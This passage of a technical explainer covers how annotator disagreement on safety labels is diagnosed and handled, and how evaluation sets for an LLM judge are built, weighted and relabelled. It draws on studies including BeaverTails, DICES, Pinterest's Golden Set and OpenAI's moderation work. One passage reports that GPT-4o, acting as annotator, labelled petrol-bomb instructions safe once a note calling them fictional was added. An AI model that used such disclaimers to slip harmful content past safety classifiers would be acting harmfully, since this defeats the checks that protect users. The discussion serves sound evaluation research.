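To make a list of concepts, the researchers first used GPT-4o to extract safety-relevant words and phrases from BeaverTails, a public dataset of chatbot exchanges with safety labels. They removed near-duplicates, grouped the rest and had GPT-4o name each group, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder", for example, became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts, ranging from "weaponry" to "pet care". The researchers then matched each exchange with about ten concepts on average, using an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. The concepts record what a text mentions but not whether it is harmful, so differences in how annotators interpret the same content should appear in the models.

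The researchers used two kinds of model. Both treat a text as safe unless its concepts count against it. Non-negative logistic regression gives each concept a weight:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₄₈₃c₄₈₃))), with every w ≥ 0

Here c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, w is the concept's weight, and b is a baseline, which is negative after training. In the model for GPT-4o as an annotator, "weaponry" had a weight of 1.33 and "substances" a weight of 1.19. If the baseline were −2 (an invented figure), a text that matched only "weaponry" would have a probability of 0.34, and one that matched both concepts would have 0.63.

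The other kind is a list of OR-of-ANDs rules. Each rule names one or more concepts, and text counts as unsafe if all the concepts in any one rule are present. For example, GPT-4o's list includes weaponry OR evasion techniques OR (substances AND drug consumption methods). Such a list is easier to read than a table of weights.

In both kinds, a concept can only make a text look less safe. This prevents silly rules, such as treating a text as safe because it mentions food, but it also makes exceptions hard to represent. For example, an annotator might object to slurs except in quotations. The model can represent that simple policy only if the list has a separate concept for unquoted slurs.

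### How well the models predict labels

Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method with five language models as annotators. Each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the BeaverTails sample, which covered drugs and weapons. The table shows how accurately the Annotator Policy Models predicted each annotator's labels on texts not used in training. It also includes results for WildGuardMix, a second safety dataset, and for the human labels that came with each dataset. Recall is the share of texts the annotator labeled "unsafe" that the policy model also predicted as unsafe.

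| Annotator | BeaverTails: regression | BeaverTails: rules (recall) | WildGuardMix: regression | WildGuardMix: rules (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82% | 83% (78%) | 74% | 76% (56%) |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 81% (75%) | 74% | 77% (62%) |
| Qwen2-7B | 73% | 71% (53%) | 79% | 79% (48%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 76% | 73% (47%) | 79% | 80% (54%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 81% | 80% (72%) | 77% | 77% (55%) |
| Original human labels | 90% | 91% (88%) | 76% | 77% (62%) |

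The paper's abstract reports accuracy of over 80%, which is true of three of the five language models on BeaverTails and none on WildGuardMix. Recall is more worrying, because the rules missed between 38% and 52% of what the language models flagged on WildGuardMix. The absence of a rule is therefore weak evidence that an annotator doesn't care about something. Some rules also look accidental. The published WildGuardMix rules for both GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B treat any text that matches "vaccination" as unsafe, perhaps because the few such texts in the data contained misinformation.

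In a controlled test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. Comparing the two resulting models correctly identified this difference. The result is encouraging, but the concept list covers weapons and drugs in detail, and real annotators rarely differ so neatly.

The researchers also ran a counterfactual test to see whether the concepts influenced the labels or were only correlated with them. They had GPT-4o minimally edit texts that an annotator had flagged, so that the Annotator Policy Model would switch its prediction to safe. When the annotator labeled the edited texts, the new label matched the model's prediction in most cases.

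The published examples make this result less convincing. One edit turned instructions for shipping a bomb into instructions for shipping a gift. Almost any annotator would accept the new version, so the edit is weak evidence of which concepts mattered. In another example, GPT-4o left the instructions for a petrol bomb unchanged and added a note that they were fictional. GPT-4o, as the annotator, then labelled the text safe. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge such disclaimers as a failure of the method. They ran the test only on language models, so it doesn't show whether the method identifies people's reasons.

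### What people disagreed about in DICES

For human labels, Oesterling and colleagues used DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States rated every conversation, whereas most datasets use three to five raters per item. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. Balagopalan and colleagues warn about this kind of calculation. A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label.

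Oesterling and colleagues made a new list of 54 concepts for this dataset, including some for what the user or the chatbot was doing, such as "model: changing the subject". They fitted rules to each rater's labels and to the expert labels, then looked for rules that only the rater's model had. They report three patterns:

- Some raters flagged conversations in which the user said something harmful but the chatbot answered safely.
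- Some flagged replies that changed the subject without refusing the request or correcting the user.
- Some flagged follow-up questions about a harmful topic, which could encourage the user to go on.

The expert label was "safe" in the example given for each pattern. Oesterling and colleagues call the first pattern an operational failure, because the task was to judge only the chatbot's last reply. The wording of the questions may have contributed. The interface highlighted the last reply, but Aroyo and colleagues describe the questions as asking whether "the conversation" contained harmful content. Carelessness may also have contributed. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, but the 43,050 ratings that Oesterling and colleagues describe include the ones from those raters.

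The dispute about changing the subject is harder to settle. The experts could argue that a chatbot that responds to a racist remark by talking about the weather has added nothing harmful. The raters could answer that a friendly change of subject treats the remark as acceptable. Oesterling and colleagues think the raters have a point and that the policy is ambiguous. The questionnaire's wording supports their view, since one question covered both engaging in a controversial topic and "downplaying" it, and a chatbot that avoids the topic might be downplaying it. The right answer also depends on the criterion. If the student says she can't see the point of anything and the chatbot asks about her favourite films, the reply may contain nothing harmful, but it is very dismissive.

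In all three patterns the raters were stricter than the experts, but across the whole dataset the experts were usually stricter. Aroyo and colleagues found that the expert label differed from the raters' majority vote on 34% of conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and most raters said "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%. A search for rules that raters have and experts lack can't explain the 30%, because extra rules can only make raters flag more conversations. Comparing the models in the opposite direction, to find rules that experts have and raters lack, might explain it.

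### Choosing a remedy

If annotators have misunderstood the task, the developer should correct the instructions, give the annotators practice items with known answers, and have the affected items relabelled. Changing the policy would be a mistake. For the first DICES pattern, it might be enough to show the user's messages in grey and ask about "the chatbot's last reply" in every question.

If a policy clause is ambiguous, somebody has to rewrite it and add a decided case, for example that changing the subject after a mention of suicide is always a violation. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each item, because most projects lose this information. When two annotators disagree on a label, the clause is probably vague if they both cited it, and the clauses may conflict if they cited different ones. Annotators may also choose a clause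 to justify a label they had already decided on, so it's worth comparing the recorded clauses with what an Annotator Policy Model infers from the labels.

When raters disagree because their values differ, better instructions won't change what they believe, and someone has to decide whose view the judge should follow. This kind of disagreement is hard to separate from disagreement caused by ambiguity. The question of whether a chatbot can safely change the subject came up again when Oesterling and colleagues fitted models to demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot spoke warmly about nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues warn against using such group patterns to predict an individual's views.

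To tell whether people disagree because a clause is ambiguous or because their values differ, the developer could clarify the clause, then ask the same people to apply it again and give their personal opinions. If their labels now agree but their opinions still differ, the clarification has resolved the ambiguity, and the remaining disagreement is about values. Criteria drift complicates this comparison because some people will have changed their minds simply from reading more replies.

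### What majority vote discards

Many developers skip this diagnosis and use whichever label gets the most votes. That works well when annotators make mistakes independently. If five annotators each mislabel 20% of items at random, the majority will be wrong on only about 6%. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which applies majority voting to labels from language models, argues that the method is easy to understand and needs no training data. It also cites earlier studies in which voting outperformed more complicated statistical methods when there were 10 to 20 fairly reliable annotators.

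Majority voting can't correct a mistake that most annotators share, such as labeling the user's message instead of the reply. It also gives an 11–9 split the same label as a unanimous verdict, and it hides who dissented. Suppose 6 of 20 annotators have lived with depression, and all six flag replies that skip over a hint of suicide. If nobody else does, they are outvoted 14–6, and the judge learns that such replies are acceptable.

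Oesterling and colleagues also found rules in DICES, for most demographic groups, that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. They suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's model. This would protect people whose concerns the majority vote overrides, but it could only make the judge stricter, so it wouldn't help a group that found the majority too cautious.

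### Expert adjudication

The developer can have experts settle disputed cases instead. This makes most sense when annotators are applying a policy, because the person responsible for the policy can say what it was meant to say and record the answer. Experts may also recognise a danger that most people miss, which could explain why only the experts considered some DICES conversations unsafe. But those labels could equally reflect a company's caution. The experts wrote the rater guidelines and oversaw safety evaluations, so they weren't a neutral check on the policy.

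Experts also disagree with each other. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI replies about mental health were therapeutically appropriate, and attributes this to their different professional frameworks. A developer who hired one psychiatrist to settle what counts as dismissive would get consistent labels and might never learn that another psychiatrist would have decided differently.

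### Keeping the full distribution

Another option is to keep all the votes. If 13 of 20 annotators flag a reply, its "soft label" is 0.65, and the developer can train a model to predict that number. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that soft labels preserve legitimate disagreement and have improved predictions in several settings. Soft labels also distinguish borderline cases from clear ones.

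Estimating the distribution takes many annotators. If 40% of users would call a reply dismissive, the share in a random sample of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points, versus 5 points in a sample of 100. A coarser scale needs fewer annotators. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which describes a dataset for guardrails that handle images and text, uses five levels because a yes/no majority vote hid too much uncertainty. It derives the levels from the combined verdicts of three guardrail models, though, and disagreement among three models is a poor substitute for a survey of users.

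A soft label alone doesn't determine whether a guardrail should block a reply or let it through. Careless answers can also look like a sincere minority view. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) objects that a developer often needs to know who disagrees and why, which a percentage doesn't show.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

Jury learning requires the developer to choose whose judgments determine the verdict. Gordon and colleagues train a model to predict how each individual annotator would label a new comment. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example twelve people of whom six are women. The system repeatedly draws juries with that makeup from the pool of annotators, predicts each member's score and averages the scores within each jury. The verdict is the median of these averages.

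In an invented example, annotators in group A would give a comment a toxicity score of 0.6 and those in group B would give it 1.3, on a scale where anything above 1 counts as toxic. A jury with six people from each group averages 0.95, so the comment stays up. With five from A and seven from B, the average is 1.01 and the comment is removed. Gordon and colleagues' system can search for the smallest change in jury membership that would reverse a verdict, which shows the developer how much the verdict depends on who is on the jury.

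"Jury Learning" tested its method on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. A standard classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average, compared with 0.61 for jury learning. The standard classifier was much worse at predicting Black annotators' ratings (an error of 1.12) than Asian annotators' (0.83), while jury learning's errors for the two groups were 0.65 and 0.62. When online moderators designed their own juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original dataset implied, and 14% of the classifications changed. This shows that a jury's composition affects the classifications, but not that the new ones were better.

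Demographic groups are a crude way to choose jurors. When Gordon and colleagues gave their model only the annotators' group memberships, the error was 0.81, so group information accounted for about a third of the improvement. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites research in which individual behaviour and moral values predicted safety labels better than demographics did, but adds that this data is expensive to collect. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how much they agree with one another. These groups may capture annotators' differences better, but it would be harder to explain to users how jury seats were divided among them.

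The jurors' votes are also predictions, and for small groups the model has to base them partly on other people's labels, which can erase the views the developer wanted to include. The method needs personal information about annotators, and a developer could choose a jury to get a convenient result. For the dismissive-reply judge, jury learning seems worth the trouble only if the survey of opinions shows that some identifiable group, such as people who have used crisis services, consistently disagrees with the policy. Until then, annotators can apply the policy while its owner settles disputes. The developer should store every label, because individual labels can't be recovered from a majority label.

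## Building an evaluation set to test the judge

A random sample of the chatbot's real conversations is the obvious starting point for the dismissive-reply judge's evaluation set, because the scores will then measure how well the judge performs on the traffic it has to handle.

A random sample will contain very few violations, though. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube estimates the share of videos that break its rules. An estimate within 20% of the true share requires a sample with roughly 100 violating videos, and for the rarer policies YouTube's random samples often contained none. If 1% of a chatbot's replies are dismissive, experts would have to read about 10,000 replies to find 100 dismissive ones.

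### Adding rare violations

Developers can find more violations by sampling more heavily where an older classifier, or some other cheap signal, suggests trouble. Pinterest does this every day to measure how often users see content that breaks its policies, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe. An item's chance of selection is proportional to

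w = C × (s + ε)

where C is the number of times users saw the item, s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, and ε is a small constant that keeps every item in the draw. In three policy areas, the sample contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as it would have if Pinterest had sampled by views alone.

Oversampling also changes the scores that a judge receives. Suppose, in an invented example, that a cheap classifier sorts 100,000 replies into a small high-risk group and a large low-risk one, and experts label 500 from each:

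| Group | Replies in traffic | Labelled | Each one stands for | Dismissive: caught | Dismissive: missed | Acceptable: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 2,000 | 500 | 4 | 180 | 20 | 60 |
| Low-risk | 98,000 | 500 | 196 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Counted directly, the judge's precision is 182 / 247, or 74%, and its recall is 182 / 205, or 89%. To correct for the oversampling, the developer multiplies each count by the number of replies that each labelled reply stands for, which is 1 divided by its chance of selection:

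- True positives: 180 × 4 + 2 × 196 = 1,112
- False negatives: 20 × 4 + 3 × 196 = 668
- False positives: 60 × 4 + 5 × 196 = 1,220

Precision is now 48% and recall is 62%. Precision falls because violations are much rarer in real traffic than among the labelled replies. Recall falls because the classifier mostly found obvious violations, which are also easy for the judge to detect.

The corrected figures are less precise than they look. Three missed replies account for 588 of the 668 false negatives, and if the judge had caught just one of them, recall would be 73%. A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size, where a is the weight of each case:

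ESS = (Σa)² / Σa²

For the 205 dismissive replies, it is about 16. Labelling more low-risk replies would help. Liu shows that, for estimating how common violations are, the best sampling rate for a group is proportional to the square root of its violation rate. Violations are 40 times as common in the high-risk group (40% against 1%), so its sampling rate should be only about six times as high. Of the 1,000 labels, roughly 114 would go to the high-risk group, and the recall estimate would improve too. Liu also recommends drawing between 10% and 50% of the sample without regard to the risk score, in case violations start to appear among replies the classifier scores as low-risk.

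Some of the sample must come from cases the current system lets through, or the evaluation won't show what that system misses. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a production system for triaging low-quality content, audits some of the items the system passes automatically and weights the results in the same way.

### Adding boundary cases

The developer will also want boundary cases, such as a reply with one sentence of sympathy and a crisis-line number. People usually pick these cases by hand, so each one's chance of selection is unknown and weighting can't correct for how they were chosen. It's better to report the judge's score on them separately.

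Adding examples that annotators disagree on would lower the overall score even if the judge stayed the same. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each chatbot turn and compared a judge model's yes/no verdicts with the most common label. The judge scored 0.93 where all five people agreed, 0.80 where three or four did, and 0.755 where only two did.

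### Expert labels, reasons and a locked test set

Experts should label each case before they see the judge's verdict, so that it can't influence them. For a subjective criterion, at least two experts should label each case separately and then discuss the ones they disagree on. The developer should keep the experts' first labels as well as the final one, because the judge's verdict on a case they initially disagreed on is weaker evidence of how good the judge is.

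Recording the reason for each label is also useful. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* does this for an invented app that writes company mottos. It fails the motto "Experiencing the prehistoric era" for a children's dinosaur playground because the wording is too formal for children. If the judge passes the motto, the developer can compare the judge's explanation with the recorded reason and see what it overlooked. The judge might also fail the motto for having nothing to do with dinosaurs, which would count as agreement with the label even though the judge's reason is wrong.

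The developer then splits the cases into a development set, for trying out prompts and studying mistakes, and a test set that nobody uses for tuning. Replies from the same conversation should go in the same set, since near-copies of development cases would make the test too easy.

### Pinterest's reference set

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more complete published systems of this kind. The system centres on the "Golden Set", a collection of items that subject-matter experts have labelled. Pinterest trusts labels from the policy's writers most, followed by those from these experts, then experienced team leads, and finally the large human teams and language models that do most of the labelling. Because the experts' labels are expensive, Pinterest prioritises accuracy and variety over size in the Golden Set.

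Pinterest measures variety with "semantic coverage". An embedding model processes each image, and a second model assigns the image to one of 256 clusters. Coverage is the share of clusters that contain at least one item from the set:

coverage = clusters observed / 256

A second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the mix of clusters in the set, P, with the mix in live traffic, Q:

JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

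M is the average of the two mixes, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. The result is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With only two clusters, a set split 50–50 and traffic split 90–10 have a divergence of about 0.15. Pinterest accepts some divergence because it oversamples rare content on purpose.

To extend coverage, Pinterest trains a classifier to predict whether an item already belongs to the Golden Set. Candidates come from sources such as user reports and samples of traffic. The candidates that look least like existing items go to the experts first, and each batch produces a new numbered version of the set.

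These measures can miss important gaps. A cluster counts as covered once the set includes one item from it, and the clusters group images by appearance rather than by how the policy applies to them. A text version for the dismissive-reply judge might group replies by subject, such as exams or illness, and show full coverage even if the set contained no subtly dismissive replies.

Pinterest checks the labels of everyone who labels content against the Golden Set, and measures how well labellers agree using Cohen's kappa. Low kappa suggests an unclear policy or poor training. If kappa is high but the labels are often wrong, the labellers probably misunderstand part of the policy in the same way, and the remedy is to retrain them on that part.

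### How people and models compared

Tian and colleagues report results for a Golden Set of adult content with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The figures below are differences, in percentage points, from the scores of one non-expert human reviewer. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that a labeller flags, and "informedness" is recall minus that rate. Engineers tuned each prompt either to keep false positives low or to balance false positives and false negatives.

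| Labeller | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three non-experts | +2.5 | +4.0 | +3.4 | −2.8 | +6.8 |
| GPT-5, balanced | −8.2 | +13.5 | +3.1 | +16.5 | −3.0 |
| GPT-5, low false positives | −1.0 | −10.3 | −6.8 | −0.5 | −9.8 |
| GPT-4.1, balanced | −10.9 | +9.0 | −0.5 | +20.0 | −11.0 |
| GPT-4o, balanced | −10.8 | +6.6 | −1.5 | +18.9 | −12.3 |
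| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced | −19.8 | +22.5 | −0.5 | +47.7 | −25.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, low false positives | −19.0 | +19.5 | −1.0 | +43.5 | −24.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, balanced | −23.0 | +22.6 | −2.7 | +57.2 | −34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low false positives | −18.1 | +17.3 | −1.2 | +39.9 | −22.6 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that the language models perform about as well as a single non-expert. That is roughly true by F1, but every model had lower informedness than the human reviewer. A false positive rate can't be below zero, so Gemini 2.5 Flash with the balanced prompt must have flagged at least 57% of the acceptable items. F1 hardly reflects this because it ignores true negatives. On a set that is half violations, a labeller that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67%. The set deliberately includes hard cases, so the models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary content.

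The engineers also tuned the prompts on the Golden Set, and Tian and colleagues don't describe setting aside a separate part for final testing. If anything, this should have raised the models' scores. Pinterest hasn't published the size of the set or any absolute scores, so outsiders can't tell how uncertain the differences are.

Newer models did better in Dobi and colleagues' tests on two unnamed policy areas, where the baseline was again one trained non-expert reviewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 was higher than the reviewer's by 0.2 points in one area and 2.4 in the other, while Claude Opus 4.6's was lower by 8.8 and 4.1 points. A majority vote of three model calls came within 2 points of the reviewer in both areas, with a false positive rate 2.7 points lower in one and 0.6 points higher in the other. Three human reviewers voting together still did better, with an F1 about 3 points above the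 single reviewer's.

Pinterest also uses the Golden Set to monitor the language model that measures how common violations are. Three human reviewers per item used to do this job, at more than 30 times the cost. Testing the model on newly added items shows whether it handles new kinds of content. Engineers also rerun the same model and prompt on an old version of the set. Any change in the score must then come from a technical fault or randomness in the model.

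### How many cases are enough

Few developers have Pinterest's resources. Chrome for Developers recommends 30 to 50 labelled pairs of inputs and outputs for a first judge, with more failures than passes, for example 20 failures and 10 passes. The developer revises the prompt until the judge matches the human labels on, for example, 85% of cases, and then tests it on 20 new cases.

That is enough to find serious problems but not to measure accuracy closely. Suppose a judge agrees with the reference labels in 45 of 50 randomly chosen cases. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion, is

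(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9, n = 50 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so a judge that is wrong on one case in five could plausibly have scored this well. With 450 agreements in 500 cases, the interval narrows to 87%–92%. A score of 17 out of 20 on the final exam meets the 85% target exactly, but its interval is 64%–95%. The formula assumes a simple random sample, so a weighted set needs a different method. Liu uses a version that combines intervals from several risk groups.

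Chrome for Developers also suggests "bootstrapping", or drawing many random samples of 30 cases from the set, with repeats allowed, and checking how much the score varies. Large swings mostly show that the set is small, although according to the guide they show that the judge is unreliable. The score of any judge that is right on 90% of cases will typically vary by 5 or 6 points between samples of 30. Resampling also can't show how the judge handles kinds of cases that are missing from the set.

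### When the reference labels are wrong

A larger set won't help if the labels are wrong. Suppose the judge and the reference labels are each right 90% of the time on a yes/no question, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If a judge and the expert labels are each right on 90% of yes-or-no cases, and their errors are independent, the judge would be expected to score 82% against the labels. In 9 of the 18 disagreements per 100 cases, the judge is right and the label is wrong. Even a perfect judge would score only 90%. If the judge and the experts made exactly the same mistakes, the judge would score 100%. Label errors can therefore make a judge look worse or better than it is, depending on whether it shares them.

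Expert labelling errors distort the results more when violations are rare. If 0.1% of replies are violations and experts wrongly flag 0.1% of the acceptable ones, about half of the replies labelled as violations are really acceptable. A perfect judge would then appear to miss about half of all violations.

Work on image recognition suggests that choosing hard cases for a test set also brings in more mislabelled ones. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that test sets derived from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, have 1.7 to 5.8 times as high a rate of label errors as ImageNet itself. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined a set of difficult ImageNet-style pictures and found that 42% to 48% of the five best models' apparent errors were on pictures that checks had flagged as mislabelled. These figures may not hold for text, but labels on boundary cases are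 probably more worth rechecking than labels on easy ones.

When experts recheck the cases where the judge disagreed with them, they should also recheck a random sample of the cases where it agreed, without knowing which are which. Rechecking only the disagreements would bias the test, because each correction turns a disagreement into an agreement and so can only raise the judge's score.

### Comparing the judge with people

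A judge can agree with a human labeller more often than two human labellers agree with each other, although developers often treat the agreement between labellers as the highest score a judge could reach. For example, two people who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree with each other on 82% of cases, but a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 90%.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulated annotators to test whether a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Each case had a number that affected how likely annotators were to label it positive, so the labels followed a pattern but were very noisy. A simple model trained on 1,000 of these labels learned the pattern and always gave the more likely answer. Over 100 runs, the average kappa was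 0.16 between annotators and about 0.35 between the model and the annotators. The model's advantage could disappear when the annotators relied on information that it lacked.

In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and a judge model scored 168 images. The judge's weighted kappa with the majority verdict was 0.729, higher than the kappa between any two of the people. That comparison favours the judge, because a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's. In a fairer comparison, the judge's scores correlated at 0.698 with the average of all four people's scores, while each person's scores correlated at between 0.587 and 0.657 with the average of the other three.

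Beating a single human rater may not be much of an achievement for a judge. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored recordings of people speaking a second language. A single rater's scores correlated at only about 0.6 with the average of all 80, although a scorer could in theory reach 0.99.

Human agreement still helps show where a judge falls short. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judge models with three people. Agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people on answer quality, but only 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective criteria. The models' larger shortfall on those criteria isn't explained by the fact that people found them hard too.

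### Reusing the set and relabelling it

Each time a developer changes the judge's prompt and keeps the version that scores best, some of the improvement will be luck. Suppose 20 versions of a prompt are each right on 85% of all cases, and their errors are unrelated. On a development set of 50 cases, the top score would average about 94%. Real versions of a prompt share many of their errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows with each round of changes. The developer may also add instructions that fit only particular cases in the set.

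A locked test set avoids this only until the developer uses its results to revise the judge. If a judge fails the final test, Chrome for Developers advises broadening the prompt and examples. The developer will then know something about the 20 test cases, and should move them to the development set and replace them with 20 new ones.

Labels can outlast the judge they first tested. A new judge can simply run on the same cases. Developers can also use the set to correct the judge's measurements of a chatbot, with a formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

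true share of good replies = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of replies the judge passes, q₁ is the share of good replies it passes, and q₀ is the share of bad replies it rejects. If p is 30%, q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 70%, the answer is zero, because this judge would pass 30% of replies even if all of them were bad. In that example, Lee and colleagues calculate that it takes about 200 labelled cases to get a 95% interval narrower than 10 points. They treat the human labels as correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the same cases can be reused for a new chatbot only if the judge's error rates stay the same on its replies. Labelling a small sample of those replies would test whether they do.

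When the criterion changes, some old labels may become wrong. Suppose the developer decides that repeating a crisis-line number is dismissive if the user has already called it. In a set of 400 replies, that might turn 12 acceptable replies into violations. Until someone updates the labels, a judge that applied the new rule correctly would be marked wrong on those 12. After the update, a judge that had passed all 12 would lose 3 percentage points of accuracy, even though its verdicts were the same.

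When its policy changes, Pinterest has its experts relabel the existing Golden Set under the new policy and keeps both sets of labels. Comparing them shows how many items changed category before anyone changes a model. Pinterest then tests every labeller against only the new labels. A smaller developer could use the recorded reasons to find the cases that the change might affect, then relabel only those and a random sample of the rest. If a rewording isn't meant to change the policy, the developer needs to relabel only the random sample, unless some of those labels change. To compare a new judge with the old one, the developer should run both on the relabelled set, because scores from before and after the change measure agreement with different labels.

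## Choosing which cases people label next

An evaluation set shows how good a judge is, but improving the judge takes more labels, and experts have limited time to provide them. In a random sample, few replies will be dismissive, and the judge will already get most of the others right. Developers therefore often use the current model to choose which cases experts label next, a method called active learning.

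### The annotation loop

Before release, a developer can improve a judge in rounds:

1. Run the current judge on a large batch of unlabelled conversations. In the first round, this may be a general-purpose model with the policy in its prompt.
2. Pick out the cases whose labels are likely to be most useful, such as those with scores close to the threshold, and add some at random.
3. Have experts label them without seeing the judge's verdicts.
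4. Work out why the labels and the verdicts differ, then correct the labels, revise the policy or retrain the judge.
5. Test the result on the held-out evaluation set, and start again unless agreement with the experts has stopped improving.

Standard active learning skips the diagnosis and retrains on every new label as if it were correct. With a criterion like "dismissive", this would also train the judge on misclicks and on labels for cases the policy hasn't settled.

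### One round for "dismissive"

Suppose the first dismissive-reply judge scores 20,000 new replies. The developer picks 50 with scores near 0.5, 25 with scores above 0.8 and 25 at random, and two experts label all 100 separately. Three of their disagreements have different causes.

**A bad label.** A man writes that he has hardly eaten since his divorce, and the chatbot answers that plenty of people would love to lose weight that fast. The judge scores the reply 0.88. One expert flags it, but the other marks it acceptable. When the developer asks the second expert why, she says she must have clicked the wrong button. The policy already forbids mocking a user's distress, so the developer corrects the label, changes nothing else, and rechecks some of the other labels she entered that afternoon.

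Experts sometimes disagree about a case because the policy doesn't cover it. Suppose a woman asks for help with an eviction notice and mentions that her hands have been shaking for days. The reply explains her rights as a tenant, then says that it can't give medical advice. The judge gives the reply a score of 0.52, and the two experts disagree. One thinks the reply dealt with the shaking by mentioning it, while the other thinks a refusal alone doesn't help her. Training on either label would teach the judge a rule that nobody has chosen. The policy's owner decides that a refusal is acceptable only if it tells the user where to get help, and adds the case to the policy as an example. The developer then finds earlier replies that contain refusals and has them relabelled.

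**A model error.** The student who failed her exams and can't see the point of anything receives this reply: "I hear you, and your feelings are completely valid. Things will look brighter after a good night's sleep!" Both experts flag it, and the policy clearly supports them because the reply ignores a hint of suicide. But the judge gives it a score of only 0.06. The judge has probably learned that "your feelings are valid" marks a good reply, because most of the training examples containing the phrase were good. The developer adds more replies with the phrase, some dismissive and some not, and retrains the judge.

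The student's reply was in the random part of the batch. A search for uncertain cases would have missed it because the judge scored it 0.06, which is about as certain as its scores get.

The causes aren't always this easy to tell apart. Two experts who have worked together for years may agree on a label because they share an assumption that isn't in the policy, and the developer would then blame the model for a gap in the policy. Most such cases will show up if each expert records the clause they applied.

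### How OpenAI found rare violations in 2022

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early loop of this kind, which OpenAI used to build its moderation model. A large part of the problem was that some kinds of harmful content were rare. Among the sampled user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so someone reading prompts at random would need to read nearly 6,000 on average to find one hateful threat.

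In each round, the latest model scored a large random batch of real traffic, and three methods selected samples from the batch to label. Random selection kept part of the data similar to ordinary traffic. Another method drew from samples that scored above a threshold in some category, since these were likely violations. Uncertainty sampling took the samples with scores closest to 0.5.

The researchers compared their selection strategy with random sampling, running each once. Both runs started with 6,000 labelled public examples and had three rounds, each adding about 2,000 labelled samples from a pool of 500,000. The table gives the share of selected samples that fell into some of the categories.

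| Category | Random sampling | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |

At these rates, three rounds would yield about 5 examples of self-harm from random sampling and 111 from active learning. The model trained on the actively selected samples also improved more in every category.

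Both versions used the same labelling process, so this experiment is fairly direct evidence that case selection matters. It doesn't show which selection method made the difference. Sampling from high scores targets violations directly, so it may have supplied most of them, with uncertainty sampling adding little.

Markov and colleagues also had to find bad labels. Checking random samples was nearly useless, because almost all of them were harmless and annotators rarely mislabelled those. For each category, auditors instead checked 10 samples that annotators had labelled as violations and 10 to which the model gave a probability above 50%. The team also periodically split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They flagged samples whose labels contradicted the model's prediction. Auditors checked some of these, and if more than 30% had wrong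 labels, annotators relabelled all the flagged samples. This is an easy way to look for mistakes in a training set, because a model can't have memorised labels it has never seen.

### Using disagreements to rewrite the policy

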